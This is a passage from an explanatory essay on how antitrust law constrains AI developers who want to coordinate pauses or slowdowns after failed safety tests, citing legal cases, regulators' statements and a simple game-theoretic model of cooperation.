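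Felstead's article on pausing examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor fall between the two. They are easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that would make the pause hold, such as verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove in court that there was an agreement.

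Antitrust law may not accept safety as a reason to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition endangered the public. AI developers could reply that the dangers of AI are far greater and fall on people outside the market. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports a bolder defense by David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law protects restrictions that are a subordinate part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers weakened their position by calling for a slowdown instead of proposing joint safety procedures that would also delay releases.

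An agreement on safety can also break the law if it keeps companies from doing more. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Developers that all promised eight weeks of tests would face less legal risk if each remained free to test for longer.

The legal risk acts as a fine on cooperating. Suppose lawsuits cost each member 2 per period for as long as the agreement lasts. The critical discount factor of the tenfold version of Large rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Small's income under the agreement falls from 3 to 1, which is what it earns when everybody skips testing, so it has no reason to join. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported one such lawsuit, which in September 2026 accused those four developers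 of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers.

Amodei's September essay said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that one of its footnotes mentions antitrust waivers. Enforcers were doubtful. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's article on safety collaboration. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet any developer with a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

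The critics are right that a general exemption would help the largest developers most, and ABB's treatment of Powerpipe shows what a dominant member can do with an agreement. Felstead suggests a narrower change to the joint research law that would permit a pause tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. Developers can already ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a particular plan before they carry it out. General guidance would help more of them, but the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They had issued no replacement by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

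Without such a change, the legally safest course is for each developer to set its own pace and watch what the others do. That leaves only unspoken cooperation, which largely failed among the unequal firms in Fonseca and Normann's experiment. A statute that ordered every developer to stop at a defined level of danger would avoid the problem because, as Felstead notes, obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It could also cover developers outside a private agreement, at least those within the country's reach. Amodei's November essay proposed legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI research by AI systems. Without that legislation, a company that wants its rivals to slow down can do little more than slow down first.
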